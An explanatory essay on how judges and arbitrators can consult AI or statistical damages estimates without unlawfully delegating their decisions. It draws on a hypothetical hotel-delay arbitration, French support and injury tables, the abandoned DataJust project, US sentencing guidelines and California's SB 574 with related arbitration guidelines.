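# Using AI estimates in judging and arbitration without delegating the decision

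## Algorithmic estimates and the duty to decide in person

An algorithmic estimate is a figure or range of figures that a statistical model or an AI system produces for a particular legal case, such as a sum of damages or the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Judges can now get such estimates in minutes, as can arbitrators, the private individuals whom the parties to a dispute appoint to settle it in place of a court. Both are personally entrusted with the power to decide, and the law generally forbids them to delegate it, which means letting someone or something else settle a question that they are there to settle. Consulting an estimate differs from delegating to it, but it can be hard for an observer to tell which has happened.

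The difficulty is easiest to see over quantum, the amount of money to award once it is clear who is liable.

### The late hotel

In a hypothetical case, a contractor built a 100-room hotel that opened 120 days late because of the contractor's delay. Nobody disputes liability any longer, and a sole arbitrator must determine the lost profit. The evidence supports an occupancy of 60%, a price of $200 a night and variable costs (those the hotel incurs only when guests stay, such as cleaning and laundry) of 40% of room revenue. The arbitrator also has access to a tool that estimates the lost profit.

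The standard method subtracts the claimant's actual position from the position the claimant would have been in had the wrong not occurred, and deducts any costs that the wrong spared the claimant. Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025) define the loss this way in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American federal judges. With punctual delivery, the hotel would have sold 7,200 room-nights (100 × 120 × 0.6) for $1,440,000. It would have spent $576,000 of that on serving the guests, leaving $864,000.

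Anyone with a calculator can do this arithmetic. The hard part is assessing the 60%, which requires deciding whether a new hotel fills that many rooms in its first four months and whether some of those guests would have booked for a later date. The parties appointed the arbitrator to weigh the evidence on such points.

The parties will usually have to accept the outcome, too. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.* (1992), a real dispute of this sort, a construction manager had taken a fee of $600,000, plus expenses, to oversee renovations at an Atlantic City casino hotel. The work ran late, and the arbitrators voted two to one to award the hotel more than $14.5 million in lost profits. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award because the arbitrators' view of the law was at least reasonably debatable, without asking whether it would have reached the same sum. Two years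 later, the court replaced that test with an even narrower one. Where courts review awards so lightly, it matters a good deal who produced the number.

### Four kinds of estimate

Two tools may both return a dollar figure for the hotel and yet have estimated different things.

Some tools predict what courts or tribunals usually award. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, built a test for such predictions from 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which can order a state to compensate people for suffering and humiliation. No formula governs these sums. The researchers gave various models the facts of each case and the rights violated, withheld everything in the judgment about money, and compared the predictions with the Court's awards in its 2,897 most recent cases. The best model, which worked from a table of case features,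 missed by about €9,900 on average, compared with about €11,000 for guessing the same mid-range sum every time.

A second kind models the loss itself. The hotel calculation above is a very small example, and a larger model might estimate occupancy from the records of comparable hotels nearby. The distinguishing feature of this kind is that each input is a claim about the world that evidence can support or undermine. Such a model can still measure the wrong loss. Allen and colleagues cite an antitrust case, *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a damages model because it did not isolate the harm attributable to the one theory of liability remaining in the case. A model of the hotel's disappointing first year would have the same defect if it included losses caused by a weak tourist season.

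When someone describes a case to a language model and asks for a number, it may be unclear what the number estimates. It could be a prediction of the award, a calculation of the loss or some blend of the two, and the wording of the prompt can change the number. In the human-rights test, GPT-5.4 missed by about €25,400 on average when it received only the case and a request for a figure, and by about €16,300 when the prompt first led it through the relevant considerations. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so those error sizes will become outdated. Better models will not remove the ambiguity, but the user can remove much of it by asking for a loss calculation that shows every input. The user can then examine the calculation as if an accountant had written it.

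A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another offence if released. It does not answer the legal question of whether to release the defendant, because someone must still decide how much risk justifies detention.

The difference between the first two kinds causes the most trouble in damages cases, because an estimate can predict an award well without measuring the loss well. Pu and colleagues say their benchmark measures "fit to the Court's realised practice rather than legal correctness", and they warn against using it to inform actual decisions. In a case with 195 applicants, one language model predicted €1.5 million, seemingly by multiplying a sum per person by the number of people. That is quite a sensible way to measure harm, but the Court had awarded €7,500. When the researchers showed two AI agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning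 on compensation, the agents' average error fell by about half, even though the amount a party claims is not evidence of what it suffered.

The same would hold for the hotel. If past tribunals tended to split the difference between the parties' figures, or if owners in past cases kept poor records and recovered little, an accurate predictor would reproduce those patterns. Its figure might closely match the likely award without providing any information about how many rooms this hotel would have filled. This is not a defect for a party considering a settlement, who wants to know what the tribunal will probably do. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of arbitration services, launched a tool for this purpose, the Resolution Simulator, in March 2026. According to *From Algorithms to Awards*, by the law firm Blakes, it generates non-binding decisions that model how a neutral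 arbitrator might analyse the claims. An arbitrator who consults such a tool is in an odder position, because the tool is predicting the arbitrator's own decision.

Prediction is arguably more relevant where there is no market loss to measure, as with humiliation. A court that wants to treat like cases alike then has to look at what it awarded before. Lost room revenue, however, can be measured from financial records.

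### A scale of use

How the decision-maker uses the figure matters as much as what the figure is, and the possible uses range from harmless to plainly forbidden.

| Use | What the figure does | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic aid | Carries out a sum whose inputs the decision-maker has already found | A spreadsheet multiplies rooms, days, occupancy and price |
| Evidence from a party | Supports one side's case, and the other side can attack it | The hotel's expert presents an occupancy model and faces cross-examination |
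| Reference point | Offers a comparison with the decision-maker's own assessment, without binding force | The arbitrator works out a loss and looks at how far the tool's figure differs |
| Default | Stands unless someone shows a reason to depart from it | The contractor must prove that the tool's figure is too high |
| Binding result | Fixes the amount | The arbitrator copies the tool's figure into the award |

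The first two uses are old. Allen and colleagues note that a simple formula sometimes makes expert testimony on damages unnecessary. When a party offers a model through an expert, American federal courts ask whether it is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and opponents now routinely try to have such testimony excluded. A number the decision-maker looks up alone doesn't get this scrutiny because, unlike evidence, it isn't in the record, the material that both sides have been able to answer.

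A reference point does not replace the independent evaluation, meaning the decision-maker's own weighing of the evidence and arguments. It may prompt a second look at the 60%, but it cannot be the reason for the result. If the arbitrator treats the estimate as a default, however, the tool's figure stands unless the party who dislikes it shows why it is wrong, even though the hotel would ordinarily have to prove its loss. A legislature can shift that burden openly, and the parties may be able to agree to shift it, but an arbitrator who privately treats the estimate as right until shown otherwise shifts it without telling anyone.

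Some arrangements are hard to place on the scale from their description alone. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) describes an opt-in AAA procedure in which an AI system analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award with brief reasons, and a human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. Whether the draft is a reference point or something closer to a binding result depends on how much of the record the arbitrator reviews before approving it. The law firm draws a similar distinction for an arbitrator acting alone. Asking an AI system to find authorities on limitation clauses resembles ordinary research, but asking whether the claimant is entitled to damages invites the system to decide the claim.

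### Where the duty comes from

The sources of the legal duty to decide in person suggest that it does not depend on machines making mistakes, and so would not weaken as the tools improve.

A judge's duty to decide in person comes from holding public office. Felsky and Eltis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, written for the Canadian Judicial Council, state that no judge may delegate decision-making to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". The state gave the authority to the judge, whose office carries an independence and accountability that even a brilliant clerk lacks.

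An arbitrator holds no public office and is chosen by the parties, perhaps for a knowledge of construction or a reputation for care, and they agree to accept that person's judgement. Appleton, in *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI*, traces the resulting rule that arbitrators must decide in person to *Sacheri v. Robotti*, a 1989 decision in which, on Appleton's account, Italy's Court of Cassation held that an arbitrator had improperly handed the adjudicative function to an outside expert. The arbitrator could take advice, but the expert had supplied the analysis on which the award rested, so the parties had received the judgement of somebody they never chose. Appleton finds the same rule in the English case *P v. Q* (2017), which concerned how much a tribunal's secretary may do, and in the Quebec Superior Court's annulment of an award in *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026), where the helper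 was generative AI. Appleton directs a programme that trains arbitrators to comply with this rule, and so has an interest in the rule appearing firm and universal. But the core of the argument follows from what the parties agreed to and does not depend on a long line of precedent.

The Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* underlies both cases. It means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. Government could not function if this were applied literally, since ministers routinely act through officials, and courts and legislatures have allowed many exceptions for administration. The maxim still applies more strictly to judicial powers. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), for example, the House of Lords held that a board with statutory power to discipline dock workers could not pass that power to a committee. The maxim is best read as a presumption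 that whoever gave the power did not intend it to be delegated further. The giver can still permit more delegation, which is why the parties' consent can matter in arbitration, but a judge cannot extend that permission alone.

The last source is the rule that "the one who decides must hear", as Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew the case only from talking to department employees in the agents' absence. The Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not had the full hearing that the statute required, and it sent the case back so that the government would have to answer the allegation.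 Hughes called the duty "akin to that of a judge", but assistants could still gather, sift and analyse evidence.

*Morgan* covers a situation that a ban on delegation can miss. An assistant had listened to the argument, but the Secretary made the findings and signed the order, and the Court expressly set the question of delegation aside. The fault, if the agents were right, was that the Secretary decided without having considered the material. The hotel's arbitrator would commit the same fault by signing the award and accepting full responsibility for it, but taking the sum from a tool without working through the occupancy evidence. Formally, nobody else would have decided anything. Yet no one with the power to act on the contractor's arguments about the 60% would have considered them, even if the sum happened to be right.

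### What reasons are for

Reasons, the written explanation of how the evidence and the law lead to the result, show how a decision-maker has carried out the duty to decide in person. They serve three purposes, the first of which is to discipline the writer. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a leading decision on how courts review administrative bodies, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada observed that drafting reasons pushes decision-makers to examine their own thinking more carefully. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov* quotes the passage, which borrows a judge's phrase, "the discipline of reasons", for this effect. An arbitrator who has to write down why 60% is right may discover that the evidence supports 50%, which would cut the hotel's loss from $864,000 to $720,000.

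Reasons also show the losing side why it lost. A contractor who reads why the arbitrator preferred one occupancy study to another can accept or dispute that reasoning, which a bare figure from a model doesn't provide. Felsky and Eltis ask that AI tools in courts give explanations that the people affected can understand and contest, and they liken this to the judge's obligation to give reasons.

Reasons also give a reviewing court something to review. Two judges in *Vavilov*, who agreed with the result but not with all of the majority's approach, called them the natural starting point for deciding whether a decision-maker acted reasonably. Not every arbitrator has to give reasons. The rules in the New Jersey casino case required only a signed, written award, and the first court to review it asked whether the arbitrators could reasonably have reached their figure from the evidence they had.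 A court can apply that test to a figure from any source. Writing reasons disciplines a person's thinking only if they have not yet settled on the answer. Even full reasons are therefore limited as proof of how someone decided, because a person can take a figure from a tool and then write a respectable explanation for it.

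## How courts already use tables and guidelines as starting points

Judges used published tables and guidelines long before anyone offered them an AI system. These suggest amounts for child support and injury compensation, or lengths for prison sentences, and appeal courts have had to decide how judges may use them. France is a useful example because its judges work with advisory tables and a binding scale, and its government tried to build an algorithm that would produce a similar reference.

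### The child support table

In 2010 the French justice ministry sent its courts a one-page table for setting child support after parents separate. *La fixation du montant des pensions alimentaires* (Sayn, Jeandidier and Bourreau-Dubois, 2012) explains the calculation behind the table. An only child costs 18% of household income according to national statistics, and the calculation assumes that the parents share this cost in proportion to their incomes. If the paying parent earns D and the other parent earns C, the child costs 0.18 × (D + C). The paying parent's share of that is D / (D + C), or 0.18 × D. The other parent's income cancels out, so the table doesn't include it.

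The table also sets aside a minimum income for the paying parent and applies a lower rate if the child spends more time with that parent. In the June 2020 version, a parent with one child, ordinary visiting rights and an income of €1,500 a month keeps the first €565 and pays 13.5% of the remaining €935, or about €126.

The leading case on the table concerned a girl born in 1999. A family judge had ordered her father to pay €110 a month from December 2010. The court of appeal in Angers thought this was too low for his income. It noted that the table gave €140 for a father earning €1,500 with ordinary visiting rights, and set that amount for the period up to its ruling in February 2012. It raised the amount to €180 from then on, because he would see his daughter only every other Sunday and the mother would bear more of the costs.

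On 23 October 2013 France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation (2013), quashed both amounts and sent the case to another court of appeal. The Civil Code makes each parent contribute according to their own resources, the other parent's resources and the child's needs. The appeal court had to set the amount from those considerations alone, but it had based its decision on a table, which was not allowed even though the table came from an official source.

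The Angers judges went through both households' wages, rents and benefits in some detail. But they used the table to get from those facts to €140, and nothing else in the judgment explained why the facts led to €140 rather than €120. The father's lawyer had argued more broadly that a judge must assess the family's situation directly, without a predetermined table. The court's short reasoning does not go so far as to ban judges from looking at the table. The ministry kept it in use. In February 2014, replying to Folliot's written question *obligation alimentaire*, the ministry told parliament that the table was only indicative and that the decision had to rest on the parents' means and the child's needs.

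A judgment that relies on a table can be overturned even if the judge says the table is not binding. Sayn describes a later case in the Mission de recherche Droit et Justice's *Barémisation de la justice*, the proceedings of a 2020 conference on such tables. A senior Paris judge had approved a court-appointed administrator's fee using a scale drawn up by the court and the profession. The judge stated that the scale bound nobody and noted that no one had raised a precise objection to how it applied. The Cour de cassation quashed the decision in 2019 because the judge had fixed the fee by reference to a scale and not solely on the statutory criteria.

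Sayn thinks this strictness has a drawback. It stops unofficial scales from acquiring authority in court, but it also means that no court ever examines whether a scale is any good. It also gives judges an incentive to consult a table without saying so, since this may avoid the risk of being overturned for citing it.

### An advisory guide and a binding scale

French judges also have a guide to compensation for personal injury. The École Nationale de la Magistrature's *Référentiel indicatif de l'indemnisation du préjudice corporel des cours d'appel* (2024) is the seventh version of a document that specialist appeal judges first circulated in 2013. The *Référentiel* states that it is purely indicative and open to revision, and that judges remain free to decide as they see fit. It aims to bring awards closer together across the country without making them uniform.

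The same authors object to fixed scales because French law compensates each victim's actual loss, which a flat, abstract amount cannot measure, and because a scale can go out of date. Yet the guide has its own chapter of figures. In an extract in the conference proceedings, pain and permanent disfigurement are each graded from 1 to 7, and each grade has a range, such as €8,000 to €20,000 for grade 4 and €20,000 to €35,000 for grade 5. The judge can choose an amount within the range, but the choice of grade matters at least as much.

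Judges have more freedom with another kind of table, which converts a future yearly loss into a lump sum. The tables in current use assume rates of return after inflation ranging from −1% to 0.3%. For a loss of €10,000 a year over a fixed 30 years, paid at the end of each year, the lump sum is about €352,000 at −1% and €286,000 at 0.3%. The Cour de cassation lets a court choose the table it finds most suitable without first inviting the parties to comment.

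It isn't obvious why this is acceptable when the child support table is not. Perhaps it is because a conversion table only converts a loss the judge has already found, while the child support table gives the answer. That would put the conversion table near the arithmetic end of the scale of use. But the rate of return is open to dispute, and here it changes the award by about €66,000. An arbitrator would be unwise to rely on the French rule to choose such an input privately.

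The scale for unfair dismissal is binding. A government ordinance of September 2017 added minimum and maximum awards to the Labour Code, measured in months of salary and rising with length of service. At an employer with at least 11 staff, an employee with three full years of service must receive between three and four months' pay. On a monthly salary of €3,000, the judge can choose any sum from €9,000 to €12,000. The judge must still decide whether the dismissal was unjustified.

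Lawyers and judges attacked this scale as an intrusion on judicial independence. Their complaint is serious, but it concerns what the state should enact. Judges who apply the scale are following the law, but they would be making law without authority if they treated the injury guide as equally binding. Sayn adds that "compulsory" can mean a duty to consult a figure or a duty to follow it, and a legal system can impose either one alone.

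### DataJust

The French justice ministry wanted a free, reliable official reference for injury awards. *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020*, published in the Journal officiel (2020), authorised it to spend two years developing an algorithm, DataJust, from appeal rulings on personal injury from 2017 to 2019. For each type of harm, the algorithm was to collect what the victim claimed, what the other side offered, any valuation from settlement talks and what the court awarded. It would also use details of the victims' injuries, medical histories and earnings.

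The decree listed four uses for the result. The government could evaluate its policies on liability and produce an indicative reference for awards. Victims and insurers could see what a claim was worth and settle, and judges could inform themselves before ruling.

Weightmans' *Artificial intelligence in French personal injury claims*, a law firm's summary, reports that the national bar council and several associations thought the project threatened full compensation and the individual assessment of each victim. They also feared for the victims' privacy. The decree required the courts to remove the parties' names before passing on the rulings, but birth dates, places of residence and medical details remained, and the people concerned had no right to object. A bar council representative quoted by ActuIA, an AI news site, was milder. The representative said the council did not oppose the project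 in principle but wanted guarantees for individuals, and complained that nobody had involved it.

In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said that compensation would remain full and judges would remain independent. The decree covered only development, and the ministry would need a second decree if the work succeeded.

La Quadrature du Net (2021), an association that defends civil liberties online, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. The court refused on 30 December 2021. According to Weightmans, it stressed that the project was still an experiment and found the data collection proportionate to its aims, especially as the data were anonymised first. The court had no finished reference to review, so its ruling is poor authority on how a judge could have used one.

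ActuIA, relying on the publication Acteurs Publics, reported that the ministry abandoned DataJust on 13 January 2022, two weeks after winning the case. The reported reasons were the complexity of the work and the resources needed to study and prevent bias. The database was also skewed because it left out every case that ended at first instance. On 25 January, member of parliament Hetzel (2022) asked the minister in *Justice prédictive DataJust* why the project had ended, what it had cost and what would happen to the data. The question lapsed unanswered when the parliamentary term ended on 21 June 2022.

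The same day, the ministry gave its own account to an audience of injury lawyers. The Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau's *DataJust* (2022) describes a team that included a single data scientist and six lawyers who labelled rulings by hand. Some rulings compensated kinds of harm missing from the standard list of injury losses. Others omitted the victim's date of birth or the severity grade.

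The amount a court awarded could differ from the value of the injury. If an injury is worth €100,000 but the victim was half to blame, the court orders the defendant to pay €50,000. An algorithm that records €50,000 as the injury's value will undervalue similar injuries by half. In cases of shared liability, the team therefore entered by hand the sum the victim would have received without the reduction. The ministry concluded that there were too many details per ruling and too few rulings, and that it could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques of the time.

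Present-day language models would do much of the extraction more easily, but they cannot recover a severity grade that the judge never wrote down or increase the number of rulings. Union syndicale des magistrats (2024), a judges' union, noted in November 2024 that the ministry was still seeking an AI-based reference for injury compensation. A later strategy report for the ministry, on the government site Vie publique, advised it to stay out of "predictive justice" for now, except to demonstrate its limits and counter its harmful effects.

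### The American starting point

American federal judges must consult the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which give a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The Guidelines were mandatory until the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* (2005) that this violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Under *Gall v. United States* (2007), the judge must still calculate the range correctly and use it as the starting point, then assess the case individually.

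In *Nelson v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed a sentence because the trial judge had presumed that the range in the sentencing guidelines was reasonable. An appeal court may presume this when it reviews a sentence within the range, but the sentencing judge may use the range only as a reference point, not as a default.

It is unclear whether judges can treat a suggested figure as only a starting point. Doriat-Duban, an economist, told the French conference that American sentences rose significantly when the sentencing guidelines were introduced, as their drafters partly intended, and kept rising after the guidelines became less binding. She could not say whether judges were complying strategically, had learned the new norm or agreed with it. Making a figure optional evidently does not remove its influence, as experiments on anchoring would suggest.

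### Do such figures make justice more equal?

The main argument for reference figures is fairness. Two children with similar needs and similar parents should not receive different support because their cases went to different judges. A table also helps a judge who is new to a field, and an experienced judge can check a decision against it. Bourreau-Dubois and Jeandidier, in *What to Expect from Child Support Guidelines?*, add that a table can sometimes encourage parents to settle by reducing uncertainty.

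Tables could instead make people less likely to settle. Doriat-Duban points out that people who dislike risk often settle because they cannot predict the judgment. If they can use a table to estimate roughly what a court would order, they have less to fear from going to court. Economic theory does not determine which effect is larger.

The main argument against reference figures is that judges can come to treat an average as a fixed rate. A table may reduce the differences between awards that come from the cases as well as those that come from the judges. It can also entrench its own assumptions. Doriat-Duban therefore prefers tables built on openly stated choices to those that only summarise past decisions, as predictive algorithms tend to do. Her distinction isn't entirely clean, because anyone who summarises past decisions must choose which cases count as similar, but a parent can at least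 argue with an openly stated choice such as 18%.

Without published tables, judges would still have their own starting points. At the same conference, Joseph-Ratineau presented a study of more than 4,000 criminal decisions. In high-volume cases such as drink-driving, judges often followed a regular pattern that nobody had written down. Some judges Sayn's team interviewed spoke of their own "inner scales". A published table can be better for the parties than these unwritten scales because they can read it.

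Two studies suggest that the child support table has a modest effect on the average award and a less consistent effect on individual awards. Sayn and Bourreau-Dubois both helped to design the table, though their results are not entirely favourable to it. In their 2012 study with Jeandidier, they calculated what the table would have given in 1,110 court of appeal decisions. The average was €264 a month under the table and €266 in the actual rulings.

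| | Courts of appeal | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment | €200 | €195 |
| Mean payment | €266 | €264 |
| Mean for a parent with one child and an income of €700–999 | €92 | €54 |

An estimate can match past awards almost perfectly on average and still be wrong for most of the people it is applied to. The table would have lowered the payment for 55% of paying parents, by a median of €60, and raised it for the other 45%, by a median of €74. It would have lowered payments for 69% of the poorest paying parents but only 30% of the richest. Since poorer parents had often separated from poorer partners, the households losing support would often have been those least able to afford it.

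That study simulated the table and did not observe anyone using it. In an experiment reported in *Do child support guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues (2023) had about 300 trainee judges each set child support in the same 48 invented cases. Half of the trainees had the table. The table reduced the spread of awards in three-quarters of the cases and increased it in the rest.

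The increase tended to occur where the father earned €1,900, the mother earned €1,000 and she asked for only €150. The table gave €192 for one child, but a French judge is not supposed to award more than a party requests. Some trainees apparently kept to €150 while others followed the table and awarded more, so the table made their awards vary more. Bourreau-Dubois thinks the artificial setting and the trainees' inexperience probably exaggerated this effect. The table raised the average award slightly, but trainees who had it awarded more than those who didn't in only 20 of the 48 cases.

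### Rules for reference figures, and where AI differs

The French and American systems share several rules. A figure binds the judge only if someone with the power to make law has made it binding, as with the dismissal scale. Neither a ministry's circular nor a working group of judges can make it binding. If the figure is advisory, the judge must assess the individual case under the criteria set by law and may not presume the figure correct. The figure also covers only part of the case, since a compensation table does not establish who caused an injury and a sentencing range does not establish guilt.

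Countries differ in how openly judges may use tables and guidelines. American judges must calculate the range and start from it, while French judges risk having a decision quashed if their reasoning gives a table as its basis. The American practice is better suited to an unfamiliar tool such as an AI estimate, because parties can only challenge a figure they know about. Sayn argues for similar openness in France. She wants the makers of these tables to publish who they are and what choices they made, so that judges and parties have grounds for departing from the tables.

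That proposal is more pressing for AI estimates. Anyone can read the child support table and see that it leaves out the other parent's income, but the user of an AI tool may not know which past cases shaped its estimate, how much weight each factor received or who made those decisions.

Payments between divorcing spouses in France can vary widely depending on the formula used. More than ten formulas are in circulation, and the conference proceedings list several in simplified form. For a couple whose incomes differ by €1,000 a month after 20 years of marriage, one formula multiplies 20% of the difference by eight years and gives €19,200. Another multiplies the whole difference by half the length of the marriage and gives €120,000. A lawyer who sees either formula can challenge it, for instance by asking why the first uses eight years. If a tool returned only the €120,000, the lawyer would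 not know what to ask. The contractor in the hotel case would have the same problem if the arbitrator took $700,000 from a tool that did not disclose which hotels it had used for comparison, or whether it had used any.

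## Finding out whether the rules allow an estimate to be consulted

Before opening the tool, the hotel's arbitrator has to find out whether the rules allow its use. These rules can come from the parties' contract, the institution that administers the case, the law of the seat (the place whose courts supervise the arbitration) and any guidelines the parties or the arbitrator have adopted. A judge looks to statutes and guidance from senior judges.

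These rules were mostly written with chatbots in mind, so an arbitrator with a damages estimate often has to work out how a rule about text applies to a number. Some rules forbid only delegating the decision. Others allow AI output as a reference, and the strictest prohibit using AI on the evidence or the reasons. Data protection law adds limits when the estimate is about a person.

### California's ban on delegation

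The governor of California signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first American state statute aimed specifically at lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. For arbitrators, the bill adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure.

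The section, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces in full, prohibits two things. An arbitrator may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on information that such a tool generated outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Almost every phrase in the first prohibition raises a question for the hotel case.

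The provision applies to "an arbitrator", so a California judge using the same tool must check other rules. The June 2026 version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a decision. The enacted version only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI use. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and consider disclosing its use in content they provide to the public.

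The Act does not define "delegate" for arbitrators. Nor does it define the word in the parallel rule that bars attorneys from delegating the practice of law, as Mayer Brown points out. On any ordinary reading, an arbitrator who copies the tool's $700,000 into the award has delegated the decision, but one who has already worked out a figure of $864,000 and then compares it with the tool's has not, at least if the difference prompts the arbitrator to go back to the evidence.

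"Any part" means the arbitrator cannot keep most of the decision and hand over the rest. Suppose a chatbot reads the two sides' occupancy studies and sets occupancy at 60%, while the arbitrator decides the price, the variable costs and the length of the delay. The chatbot has still answered the question that most of the money depends on. "Decisionmaking process" is also wider than "decision" and naturally includes weighing one expert against another.

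Read literally, the phrase would even stop the arbitrator from asking a chatbot to multiply 100 rooms by 120 days by 0.6, although the arbitrator could lawfully do the same calculation in a spreadsheet. A court seems very unlikely to annul an award over that. The legislature presumably cared about AI settling points the parties dispute, and the multiplication doesn't settle any.

The hardest word to apply is "generative". The Act covers systems that can generate "derived synthetic content", including text, images, video and audio, that emulates their training data. A regression model is a formula fitted to past data, such as the opening months of comparable hotels. It returns a number, so it probably falls outside the definition. The contractor could reply that "including" leaves the list open and that a predicted figure does follow the pattern of its data. But a legislature that wanted to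 cover every statistical model is unlikely to have described them this way.

The definition depends on what a system can generate, not what it generates on a given occasion, so a chatbot that runs a regression and reports the result is covered even if every digit comes from the regression. The same $700,000 estimate could fall inside or outside the Act depending on which software it reached the arbitrator through.

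An arbitrator would be unwise to rely on this gap. Section 1282.1 leaves the existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence in place. Even if the new section did not apply, copying a regression's output would be the same fault as relying on the human expert in *Sacheri v. Robotti*.

### What the legislature took out

Earlier versions of the bill went further, and much of their wording closely matches two sets of professional guidelines. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) circulated *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023) as a draft and published the final text in April 2024. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) published the other set, *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)*.

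The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) analysed the bill in January, when it contained six rules for arbitrators. All six were still in the bill in June, but only two remained after that.

| Rule for arbitrators | Closest guideline | January 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not delegate any part of the decision-making process | SVAMC 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Do not let AI replace independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence | SVAMC 6 | Yes | No |
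| Do not give up decision-making powers, or delegate tasks that could influence decisions | Ciarb 8.2 | Yes | No |
| Tell the parties before relying on AI information outside the record | SVAMC 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Do not assume that sources exist if the tool cannot cite them verifiably | SVAMC 7 | Yes | No |
| Take responsibility for the whole award | Ciarb 8.4 | Yes | No |

Summaries of the Act can be misleading on this point. GovBuddy's summary still lists the duty to take responsibility for the award, but the section printed below it no longer includes that duty.

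The legislature may have made the cuts to remove redundant wording. In *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection remarked that the bill listed specific duties using "various synonyms for 'delegate'" that generally seemed to fall under the basic ban. If so, the shorter section means the same as the longer one.

That is convincing for giving up one's powers, but less so for independent analysis. An arbitrator could delegate nothing and still decide without considering the evidence, as the Secretary allegedly did in *Morgan*. The rule about tasks that "could influence" a decision also goes further than the basic ban. It would have nearly outlawed using an estimate as a reference point, since there is no reason to consult a figure that could not influence the result.

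The other explanation for the cuts is opposition from the AAA, whose award-drafting service is called the AI Arbitrator. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* warned that the earlier text would make that service virtually unusable. The AAA opposed the bill unless amended and asked for "thoughtful calibration", so that the safeguards would not obstruct new technology. The Assembly committee's July list of amendments does not mention the cuts, though they may have been among the further "clarifying and conforming changes" that the bill's author had agreed to make. A court trying to determine what the legislature intended could find some support for either explanation.

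The hotel's arbitrator should analyse the evidence independently in any case, but there is less reason to interpret the Act as if it contained the "could influence" rule. The legislature had that rule before it for months and enacted a section without it. This leaves room for an arbitrator to consult an estimate after telling the parties.

The Act may also face a challenge under the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the enforcement of arbitration agreements. The Senate committee thought the bill was safe because it only guides the use of AI and doesn't affect whether claims go to arbitration. But if two companies have agreed that an AI system will draft their award, a state rule that prevented this would arguably interfere with their agreement.

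### The guidelines arbitrators may adopt

Neither set of guidelines binds an arbitrator automatically. The SVAMC guidelines apply if the parties agree to them or if the tribunal or institution adopts them. The Ciarb guidelines are meant to be used alongside the applicable law and institutional rules and do not override them.

SVAMC's Guideline 6 forbids an arbitrator to delegate any part of the "personal mandate" to any AI tool, generative or not. The draft's commentary expressly includes systems that classify or evaluate, and it is meant to exclude traditional automation that follows fixed rules. The guideline would probably cover a machine-learning model of hotel occupancy but not an ordinary spreadsheet.

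In the examples that came with the 2023 draft, an arbitrator may use AI to write a first draft of the procedural history or a timeline of key facts, and then check it against the sources. The arbitrator may not ask AI to assess the parties' evidence and put that assessment into the decision without independently analysing the facts, the law and the evidence. In the hotel case, the arbitrator could have AI draft a chronology of the construction delays and then check it, but could not paste a chatbot's verdict on the occupancy studies into the award without that independent analysis.

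A reference point falls between these examples. The arbitrator obtains something like an assessment of the evidence but also carries out an independent analysis. Since the forbidden example leaves out that analysis, the guideline seems to permit a reference point. The commentary supports this reading, as it lists predicting outcomes among the things AI can help with. The sentence on independent analysis originally appeared only in the commentary and the examples. Wolters Kluwer's *From Draft to Published Version* notes that the final version moved it into the guideline itself, the opposite of what later happened in California.

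Another of the draft's examples matches the hotel case even more closely. It treats using an AI tool to calculate damages as non-compliant unless the user discloses this and provides the information needed to assess the output. But the example illustrated a disclosure rule that SVAMC softened after practitioners objected, and the final version says that disclosure is not generally necessary and depends on the circumstances. The example therefore shows what worried the drafters but is weak authority for a firm duty to disclose.

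The Ciarb guideline is harder to apply. It invites arbitrators to consider using AI to improve the quality of their decisions, and it lists predicting case outcomes among its benefits. But Article 8.2 advises tribunals not to delegate tasks such as legal analysis or applying the law to the facts "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions", wording that California considered and dropped.

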